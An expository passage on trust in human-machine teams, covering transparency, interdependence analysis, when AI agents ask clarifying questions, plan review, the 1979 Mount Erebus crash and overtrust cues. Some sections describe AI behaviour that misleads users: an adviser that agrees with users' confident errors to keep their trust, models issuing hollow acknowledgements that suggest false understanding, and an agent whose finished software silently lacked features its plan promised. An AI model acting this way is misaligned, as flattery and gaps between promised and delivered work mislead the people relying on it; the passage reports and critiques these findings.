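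Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, distinguishes transparency, which is disclosing information, from explainability, which is clarifying it. A battery reading of 22% discloses information, but an operator who does not know why that is low also needs an explanation. Verhagen applied both to a firefighting robot that proposes intermediate destinations, explains them and then drives there by itself. Operators otherwise have to steer by camera, which works badly in smoke. A proposed destination also gives the operator a natural point to object.

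Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) argue in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* that transparency should cover a machine's social intent, its limits on the task and how it works as part of a team, as well as its reasoning. They argue that designers, testers and users should all have this information. They also recommend training people with the system in varied scenarios, so that the trainees can check whether it behaves as described.

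All this information takes up screen space, and an operator with three robots and a dozen readings for each may miss the one that has changed, even if every reading is useful on its own. A designer could keep the goal and next destination in view, show the reasons on request, and show a forecast only when it nears a limit. This makes the screen less crowded, but the designer has to guess correctly what the operator will need to see without asking for it.

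### Working out what each side needs to know

One way to avoid guessing is to start from the points where partners depend on each other. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues base a method called coactive design on this interdependence. They argue that methods for teaming people with robots have mostly focused on dividing the work or adjusting the machine's autonomy. A robot that does its own part perfectly can still be a poor teammate if nobody can help it or get help from it.

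In an interdependence analysis, the designer breaks the work into steps and asks who could do each one alone, who could help, and what the helper would need. The needs fall under three headings: what the partners must be able to see, predict and direct. For the search robot, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Step | See | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an unstable room | The operator sees that the robot is waiting for her approval | The robot estimates when she will answer, and searches nearby rooms if it has time | She approves, refuses or sends it elsewhere |
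| Find survivors in thermal images | She sees when smoke has stopped the software from examining images | She knows how much smoke it can cope with | She marks a survivor it missed, and it changes its route |
| Cross rubble | The robot detects that she has taken over the steering | She knows which slopes are too steep for it | She steers, then hands control back |

The table covers the needs of both partners. In the second row, for example, the operator may find a survivor the software missed, but the robot also needs a way to receive that information. A designer who asked only which partner was better at reading thermal images would have had no reason to build one.

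Verhagen's experiments in simulated environments support the emphasis on interdependence. The effects of transparency and explanations varied with how much the person and the agent depended on each other. The dissertation also reports "first evidence" that acting jointly with an agent makes people's trust in it more accurate. This is plausible, since someone who lifts one end of a beam while a robot lifts the other gets better evidence about the robot's grip than someone who only reads that the robot succeeded. Role-swapping in training probably helps for a similar reason.

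Engineers also need requirements they can build and test. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) wrote the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* for developers inside and outside MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. They observe that there is plenty of advice on human-machine teaming, but developers rarely use it for operational systems. Their guide sorts the advice into ten themes, including observability, predictability, directability, calibrated trust and common ground.

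The requirements for common ground cover task priorities, goals, progress, mutual support, understanding of the problem, roles and the system's capabilities. Developers first interview people who do the work, at least three to five in each role, for about 90 minutes each. They then sort the answers by theme and rewrite the general requirements to fit the system. For example, a general requirement to communicate goals might become "the display shall show whether the robot is searching or mapping, and who last changed this". This wording gives testers something they can check quickly, which a requirement that the robot "shares the operator's goals" does not.

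The interviews matter because much of what operators take for granted is not written down. An engineer working from the manual would probably give the robot a battery limit, but only someone who has searched a damaged building is likely to mention that rescuers periodically stop to listen in silence, and that a robot moving then disturbs them.

### When an AI agent should ask

Designers of a search robot can anticipate many of its tasks, but a general-purpose AI agent may get a request that nobody planned for. The agent then has to find out what the user wants, and the most direct way is to ask.

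The model of expected proficiency gives a rough idea of when a question is worthwhile. With the earlier success rates (90% with a match, 30% without), and assuming that an answer removes any mismatch:

**gain from asking = (1 − P(match)) × (0.9 − 0.3)**

When the chance of a match is 60%, asking raises the chance of success by 24 percentage points. If the user considers an interruption as bad as a six-point drop in the chance of success, the system should ask whenever the chance of a match is below 90%. To follow this rule, the system would need a reasonable estimate of the chance of a match.

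The gains can be very large when a request leaves out a lot. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, gave AI agents 100 programming tasks based on real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent started with an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, played by another language model that had the full requirements. It then had to build the software without further help. The researchers tested two models under three conditions:

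| Share of tasks that passed every test | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking the client questions closed more than half of the gap between an incomplete request and a complete one. Li and colleagues also tested each agent's understanding by asking it about the requirements in a separate run. Across nine models, the agents' software met 86% to 91% of the requirements they had described correctly, but only 34% to 68% of those they had described wrongly. Agents still misunderstood a few requirements after the client had fully explained them.

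*SWE-Clar* measures performance, not trust, and its simulated client doesn't tire of questions as a real one might. Still, it quantifies the first half of the reasoning behind the Air Force claim, which is that a client is usually right to expect poor work from an agent that has misunderstood the job.

### The right moment to ask

A question loses value as the agent commits itself to one reading of the task. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

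**value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)**

C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If a search robot would have gained 24 points from an answer at the start, but 40% of its actions since then have depended on a wrong guess, the answer is now worth at most 14.4 points.

To test this, the researchers removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it at a set point during the work. The table gives the results for office-style tasks with software tools. Each figure is the estimated probability that at least one of three attempts would succeed.

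| When the agent received the missing information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Correcting the goal early worked almost as well as giving a complete request, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, did less damage because agents could sometimes find them by exploring. Near the end of the task, correcting the inputs seemed to do more harm than good, perhaps because the agent tried to rework something it had nearly finished.

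The results for constraints followed a different pattern on a set of code-repair tasks. Agents scored 0.81 when they learned a missing rule early, 0.68 when they learned it 90% of the way through and 0.56 when they never learned it. A programmer can often change finished code to fit a rule, but a robot that learns about the weak floor after driving onto it has fewer options. Each score came from a small number of tasks, and the agents ran on models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer ones have since overtaken, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact scores.

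### The cost of being asked

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to measure the burden that questions place on the user. They give each question a base score of 1, plus as much as 1 more for being hard to read and as much as 1 more for being avoidable. A question is avoidable if, for instance, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer.

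Suppose the search robot asks, "Should I search room 4 or recharge first?" A judge might add 0.2 for reading effort and 0.1 for avoidability to a base of 1, for a total of 1.3. If the robot asks whether the door in front of it is open, the wording is just as clear, but the robot could check with its camera. With 0.9 for avoidability, the total is 2.1. The measure matches people's impressions fairly well. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human raters agreed with it 75% of the time about which took more effort.

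The researchers then limited eight language models to between one and three questions per customer-service task, again with simulated users. This cut the burden on the user by 36% to 73%, while the models kept 86% to 94% of their score with unlimited questions. Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the burden by another 13%.

Asking more questions can also make an agent's work worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that agents' performance on programming tasks often levelled off or fell as they asked more, because the extra answers contained irrelevant or unusable information.

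In a user study reported in *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), people who worked with an agent on simulated household tasks trusted it significantly more when it communicated at well-chosen moments than when it did not communicate. Needless messages interfered with the work. The agent that communicated well also helped people reach their goals faster, so they may have trusted it more partly because of its results.

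### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

An agent can only ask about what it has identified as uncertain. If it wrongly assumes that it knows what the user wants, it has no reason to ask. Many agents therefore write out a plan so that the user can correct it before the agent carries it out.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether working on the plan helps people judge when to trust it. In the study, 248 people were given six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight, with an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action as it happened, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. After the planning stage, everyone said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result.

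He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average score was between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four groups, so editing the plan made no difference overall. Three of the agent's original plans were correct and three were flawed, so someone who trusted every unedited plan would have scored 0.50. Most participants came close to this. Depending on the task and group, trust was calibrated in 75% to 97% of cases for plans that began correct, but in only 3% to 27% for those that began flawed.

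One of the flaws shows why reading a plan may not be enough to understand what an agent will do. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions in one step. A person would read this as two tasks, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. Few participants fixed the plan, even though a tutorial had explained the rule.

People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and on average they made all three of the correct plans slightly worse. Stepping in during execution was more useful on one task, a trip to Japan, where the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. About 23% of people who could change the agent's actions got a correct result, compared with about 5% of those who could not. People could probably spot an error in an actual itinerary more easily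 than they could foresee it from a plan.

Newer agents write much better plans, but people still have to decide how carefully to read them. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who develop software with AI agents. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to check or undo the work later. One had become used to pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented only deep inside another team's wiki. A reviewer unaware of the restriction would have had no reason to object.

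The researchers then built a tool, Waypoint, that sets out a plan's assumptions, decisions and tests separately so that a developer can comment on each. Sixteen developers used it for one task and the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex for another. Afterwards, agents carried out all 32 plans without further help.

| | Ordinary plan | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
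| Trust in the planning tool, out of 5 | 3.25 | 3.81 |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Developers' requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Trust rose, and 15 of the 16 developers felt that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. They may have trusted the tool more because they had more control over the plan, which is a reasonable basis for trust if the agent then does what they asked.

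It mostly did, and more often than with the ordinary plans, although the two sets of requests differed and the numbers are small. The developers could not have known this, because they rated their trust before the agents wrote any code. All 32 programs passed the tests of the basic requirements. One of them, built from an ordinary plan, still lacked the web and mobile features the plan had promised, which only someone who compared the finished work with the plan would have noticed.

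Reviewing took more than twice as long with Waypoint, which is hard to justify for a small change. One developer usually skipped planning for small features but would use the tool for large ones that affected many files. Several interviewees made the same distinction, and planned more carefully when they did not know the system well or when a mistake would have serious consequences.

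## When agreement is assumed and trust is too high

An operator who sees her search robot turn back for no obvious reason knows that something needs explaining. If she wrongly believes that the robot shares her goal, she may not notice a problem. With the earlier numbers, she would send in a robot that is actually making a map and has a 30% chance of success, when steering it herself would have given her a 75% chance.

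Excessive trust is harder to study than a loss of trust because people have nothing to complain about until they see the result. One of the best-documented cases is an air crash.

### Mount Erebus, 1979

On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight from Auckland flew into the slopes of Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. The aircraft was working perfectly, according to New Zealand judge Peter Mahon's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981).

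The DC-10's navigation system steered the aircraft between waypoints, which were positions given by latitude and longitude. Three sensor units measured its movements from departure, and a computer averaged their results to calculate its position five times a second. The system did not choose its own route, so it had far less autonomy than a search robot, but the crew still had to know where it was taking them.

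For 14 months, the last waypoint in the airline's ground computer lay about 27 miles west of McMurdo Station, the American base. The airline attributed this to a typing error, a longitude of 164°48′ east instead of 166°48′. The error moved the route away from an active volcano and over the flat sea ice of McMurdo Sound. According to erebus.co.nz's *The Flight Path Controversy*, nobody recognised the mistake partly because it looked like a sensible change.

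At a briefing 19 days before the flight, Captain Collins and First Officer Cassin saw charts with a track down the Sound. The spoken commentary described a direct track to McMurdo Station, but no map at the briefing showed the computer's route over the terrain. Mahon concluded that Collins plotted the route himself the night before he left.

Another captain had meanwhile reported the distance between the waypoint and a radio beacon near the base. About six hours before the flight departed, airline staff moved the waypoint to the beacon, and nobody told the crew. A manager testified that he had thought the shift was only 2.1 miles, too small to mention, but Mahon did not believe him.

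| | What the crew believed | Where the system was taking them |
|---|---|---|
| Longitude of the last waypoint | 164°48′ E | 166°58′ E |
| Last leg | Down McMurdo Sound, about 40 miles wide | Towards Mount Erebus |
| Ground ahead | Flat sea ice | Snow rising at 13° and then 19° |

According to Mahon, the crew's understanding of the route had been correct until that night. Their printed flight plan included the new longitude, but nobody told them it had changed.

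### Why nothing looked wrong

The crew could check the navigation system on the way south, at the Balleny Islands and at Cape Hallett, and it was as accurate as ever. After about 3,000 miles, the aircraft hit the mountain only 1.2 miles to the side of its programmed track. But these checks tested only whether the system could follow its route, not whether the last leg was the one the crew had in mind.

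The air traffic controllers at McMurdo could not correct the mistake because they had the same wrong mental model of the flight as the crew. Earlier flight plans had given them coordinates in the Sound, but the plan for this flight contained only the word "McMurdo". They expected the usual route and invited the crew to descend to 1,500 feet, where visibility was at least 40 miles.

Collins circled down through a gap in the clouds, then switched the automatic track back on. The plane was heading into a whiteout, in which light reflecting between cloud and unbroken snow removes all shadow and texture from the ground. A rising slope can then look like a level plain, even in clear air. Strips of black rock on either side of the bay below the volcano resembled the entrance to the Sound. None of the five people on the flight deck saw the mountain, although one was an experienced Antarctic commentator.

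Captain Ginsburg, a US Air Force vision specialist, told Mahon that the mind cancels small discrepancies between what people see and what they know is there, but only if they are sure of their position. The whiteout alone could have deceived the crew, but their confidence in the route completed the illusion.

Bayes' rule shows how confidence can outweigh a warning sign even without an illusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pilot is 99% sure the route runs down the Sound, then sees something three times as likely over the bay as over the Sound. The odds fall from 99 to 1 to 33 to 1, so the pilot is still 97% sure. A view equally likely in both places would leave the pilot 99% sure.

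Beaufort Island was visible from the aircraft. Collins had never flown to Antarctica before, but Mahon thought he would have realised the track had moved if he had known the island from an earlier flight.

### Where the inquiries disagreed

Ron Chippindale, New Zealand's chief inspector of air accidents, had already investigated the crash and attributed it to pilot error in June 1980. Mahon rejected this conclusion the following year. He listed ten circumstances that he thought were all necessary for the crash. In his view, the dominant cause was that the airline had changed the route without telling the crew, and no error by the crew had contributed.

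Chippindale and Mahon disagreed partly about what the crew believed. Chippindale inferred that the pilots were uncertain of their position. Mahon replied that Collins would not have switched the automatic track back on unless he had a plotted route in front of him and knew where it led. Altitude was also in dispute. The official minimum on the approach was 16,000 feet, but the New Zealand Royal Commission found that the airline had told crews they could descend to any height the McMurdo controllers approved.

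Chippindale maintained that the crew should have used the available aids to establish their position before descending. NZHistory's *Court action following Erebus disaster inquiry* quotes him as writing that their assumption about where they were going was "not sufficient excuse". Sir Rochford Hughes, a retired air marshal who advised the Royal Commission, agreed with Mahon that the organisation was to blame, but he also thought the pilot should not have trusted the navigation system implicitly.

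Later rulings did not end the argument. New Zealand's Court of Appeal and the Privy Council in London rejected Mahon's finding that airline witnesses had conspired to deceive him. That case did not concern his findings on the cause, which, in the Privy Council's view, cleared the pilots of negligence. In 1988 a US judge blamed both the airline and the crew. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern later apologised on behalf of the government and repeated that the pilots were not responsible (Ministry for Culture and Heritage, 2019).

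Part of the disagreement is about what the crew trusted. Mahon showed that they had excellent reasons to trust the system's accuracy, so their trust in its accuracy was calibrated. But they also believed that the route in the computer was the one on Collins's map, and no record of accuracy could support that belief. The crew could have tested it by comparing the day's coordinates with the map, and the airline could have corrected it by telling them about the change.

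### Cues that raise trust without raising skill

The Erebus crew had charts to support their belief. People may also trust a machine more because it resembles them in ways unrelated to its work.

Verberne, Ham and Midden, who found that people trusted a cruise control more when it shared their priorities, also studied mimicry. Participants could plan each of ten routes themselves, which was safe, or take a risk and leave it to an animated agent on a screen. The agent copied some participants' head movements after a delay of several seconds, while for the others it used the previous participant's head movements. People handed more routes to the agent that mimicked them.

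Copying someone's head movements does not make an agent better at planning routes, so its ability did not justify the additional reliance. The researchers then studied appearance by giving the agent faces that were equal blends of a standard head and a participant's own.

*Trusting a Virtual Driver That Looks, Acts, and Thinks Like You*, by Verberne, Ham and Midden, tested the idea in a driving simulator with 111 participants. People trusted a virtual driver that was similar to them more than a dissimilar one, both before and after they had experience with it. As the title indicates, the similarity covered thinking as well as looks and behaviour. The result therefore can't show how far people trusted the similar driver because it shared their goals, which is a good reason, rather than just because its face was familiar.

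The researchers hope that similarity will persuade people to let cars drive when the cars drive better than they do. This could help correct unjustified distrust, but the same face would presumably be just as persuasive in a car that drives worse.

### How rarely language models check

Simply replying in a conversation can suggest agreement. People who have not understood each other can ask for clarification. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a count in which about 3.5% of turns in a sample of British conversations involved such a request.

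*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models do the same. Research from 2024 had found that models did little to establish common ground. The 2025 study compared logs of people using OpenAI's models and Bing Chat with conversations in which a person played the assistant.

| Share of that speaker's turns | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
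|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User corrects the assistant | 18% | 3% |
| User rephrases a request | 5% | 4% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify, but the humans in this comparison were the models' own users. People who played the assistant clarified as rarely as the models did. Those people may have had less need to clarify, since their users seldom corrected them.

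The models often gave a long answer that covered several possibilities instead of asking what the user meant. They also produced too many acknowledgements, such as "I understand". Shaikh and colleagues think these gave users a false sense that the model had understood. In one set of logs, the chance that a user's message tried to fix a misunderstanding rose from 12% to 30% if the previous message had also done so.

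The researchers then built a test from 1,740 real requests. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly handled 96% of the requests that needed no question, but asked an appropriate question in only about 2% of those that needed one. These models are now well out of date, and assistants have begun to ask more questions, but the questions can make users less careful.

### When a question reassures too much

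In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave each of 180 people three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Each decision had strict requirements, for instance installation within a week. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves.

The assistant then gave an answer the researchers had prepared. Each answer followed any preferences the participant had stated, but two of every three broke one of the requirements. One answer recommended a lock that the user could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

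| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers in which the participant named the fault | 38% | 30% |

The last difference was not statistically significant. Participants who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt the assistant was better aligned with what they wanted.

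Some of the increase in acceptance was reasonable, because answers given after the questions suited people's preferences better than the randomly picked options the other group got. But an answer can match a preference and still be useless, such as a lock that someone can install themselves but that arrives a week late.

People were also less likely to catch faults in the part of the decision the assistant had asked about, naming 23% of them, compared with 37% in the part it had not asked about. They may have assumed that because the assistant had asked about installation, it had also taken care of the deadline.

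People relied on the assistant more, but their ratings of general trust did not change, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the effect. Zheng and colleagues did not test a remedy, but an assistant could perhaps end its answer by listing each requirement beside the matching part of its recommendation, so that "within a week" appears next to "two weeks".

Clarifying questions helped the agents doing freelance programming tasks a lot, so avoiding them would be a poor solution. But their benefit depends on whether the user still checks the result.

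### An adviser that agrees

A system can also win trust by agreeing with its user's judgements. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, present a mathematical model of the problem. It assumes that people keep their own answer when they are confident, and sometimes take advice when they are unsure. The probability that they take it depends on how often the AI has agreed with them on the cases they felt confident about:

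**chance of taking advice = 1 − share of confident cases in which the AI disagrees**

Suppose the search operator has to decide whether each of 100 thermal images shows a person. She is confident about 60 of them and gets 48 of those right. She is unsure about the other 40 and would get 20 right on her own. The table uses invented numbers to compare an AI that agrees with her with one whose skills complement hers.

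| Adviser | Agrees when she is confident | Accuracy when she is unsure | Images she gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 68 |
| Agreeing | 100% | 60% | 72 |
| Complementary | 60% | 90% | 77.6 |
| Switches between the two | 100% | 90% | 84 |

She always follows the agreeing adviser when she is unsure, although it is not much better than she is. She follows the complementary adviser only 60% of the time, so she loses much of the benefit of its skill.

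Amin and colleagues therefore propose the option in the last row. Their system uses one AI model that agrees with people when they are likely to be confident and another that complements them when they are likely to be unsure. In their tests, this made decisions up to 9% more accurate than a standard AI did. The tests used simulations and data on real people's accuracy and confidence, but the formula determined when people took advice. The formula's link between agreement and trust comes from earlier studies.

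A serious drawback of the proposal is that the switching adviser agrees with the operator on all 12 images she is confidently wrong about. In the model this does no additional harm, because she would never have changed her mind, but a real operator might have looked again if the adviser had disagreed. If one of those images shows a survivor, the adviser has confirmed her mistake to keep her trust for other cases.

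An adviser could instead disagree and point to the warm patch she missed. She might trust it less, but her remaining trust would be better founded.

### Can a machine share a goal at all?

Some researchers object to the idea of shared goals between people and machines. In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass questioned whether robots could succeed as teammates. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people might distrust them and not accept them on teams. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman also opposes the teammate metaphor. He would rather design machines as powerful tools under human control, with people clearly responsible for what the machines do.

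The prediction of rejection now looks too strong. In the naval game, calling a supposed machine a teammate was enough to raise people's trust in it.

The Erebus crash supports Shneiderman's concern about responsibility. The agreement that mattered was between the crew and the airline staff who set the waypoints, since the navigation system had no goal of its own. People who think of the machine as their partner may forget to ask who can change its instructions.

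One reply is that an operator does not need a machine to want anything. To predict how well a search robot will do, she needs to know that its software puts survivors first and that its actions follow from that priority. Shaikh and colleagues take a similar position on language models, using the vocabulary of human conversation to describe what models do without implying that they genuinely understand.

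But behaviour that she has already seen may not be enough. Suppose two robots have always stopped at the doors of unstable rooms, one because its software requires her approval to enter and the other because its camera cannot make out the floor in dim light. In a brightly lit building, the second robot will drive straight into an unstable room.

In a related argument from 2018, Heather Roff and David Danks wrote that trust based on predictability suits ordinary equipment, but that an autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war. Soldiers would need a deeper trust, based on understanding the system's values, beliefs and dispositions. Roff and Danks thought the procurement and training practices of the time gave soldiers no way to develop it.

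This requirement is hard to meet, but it does not depend on whether a machine has a mind. The operator needs evidence of what the robot would do in situations she has not yet seen. The robot's designers could provide some of that evidence by testing it in bright and dim light and by showing her which rule made it stop.

### Goals that change during the work

The other dispute is whether people and systems should aim for a fixed agreement on goals. The National Academies committee doubts that such an agreement would last in fast-changing military operations. New information can bring one unit's goals into conflict with another's, or make protecting civilians incompatible with completing the mission. An AI system may also face conditions unlike those in its training. The committee therefore wants researchers to study how teams adapt, negotiate and align their goals, and how trust affects this.

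Erin Chiou and John Lee use a table of each side's choices and their outcomes to show when negotiation is necessary. Suppose the fire service's search robot and the city engineers' mapping robot are in the same building. On the top floor, the search robot loses radio contact unless the mapping robot stops work to relay its signal.

| | Mapping robot keeps mapping | Mapping robot relays the signal |
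|---|---|---|
| Search robot stays below | Full map, half the building searched | 70% of the map, half the building searched |
| Search robot goes to the top floor | Full map, search robot out of contact | 70% of the map, whole building searched |

The operator should send her robot upstairs only if she trusts the other robot to relay the signal. Chiou and Lee call this cooperation, because one side has to give up part of its goal. Coordination is easier because it concerns only the timing and arrangement of joint decisions. If both robots were searching for survivors, for example, they might only need to agree on which floor each would take.

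Among people, making a sacrifice to help a partner is known to strengthen trust. If the mapping robot in this example helps, the engineers bear the loss, because they get an incomplete map. From its help, the operator learns something about the priorities the engineers gave it.

In this view, a good partner has to be directable and responsive (able to adapt effectively to the person and the situation). The committee adds that a system may need to direct people in turn, for instance by asking an operator to delay her search while it relays an urgent message.

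The main objection is that an operator cannot plan around a partner whose goals can always change. This may be why some students in the building-search game said they would rely less on the recommender that kept adjusting to them. Adaptation can also go wrong when the operator is mistaken, as with the adviser that confirms errors. Some limits, such as the rules of engagement, should not be negotiable between people and machines during a mission.

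The two positions are compatible if people decide beforehand what can change and who may change it. The operator could let the robot revise the order of rooms but require it to get her approval before entering an unstable one. The case for negotiation is based mostly on expert judgement, and the committee lists the effect of changing goals on trust as a subject for research.

Both sides need to know when anything changes. Air New Zealand had reasons to revise the route to McMurdo, and the change would have done no harm if the crew had known about it. A simple safeguard would have been to keep the old waypoint until Collins had seen the new track on a map and confirmed it.
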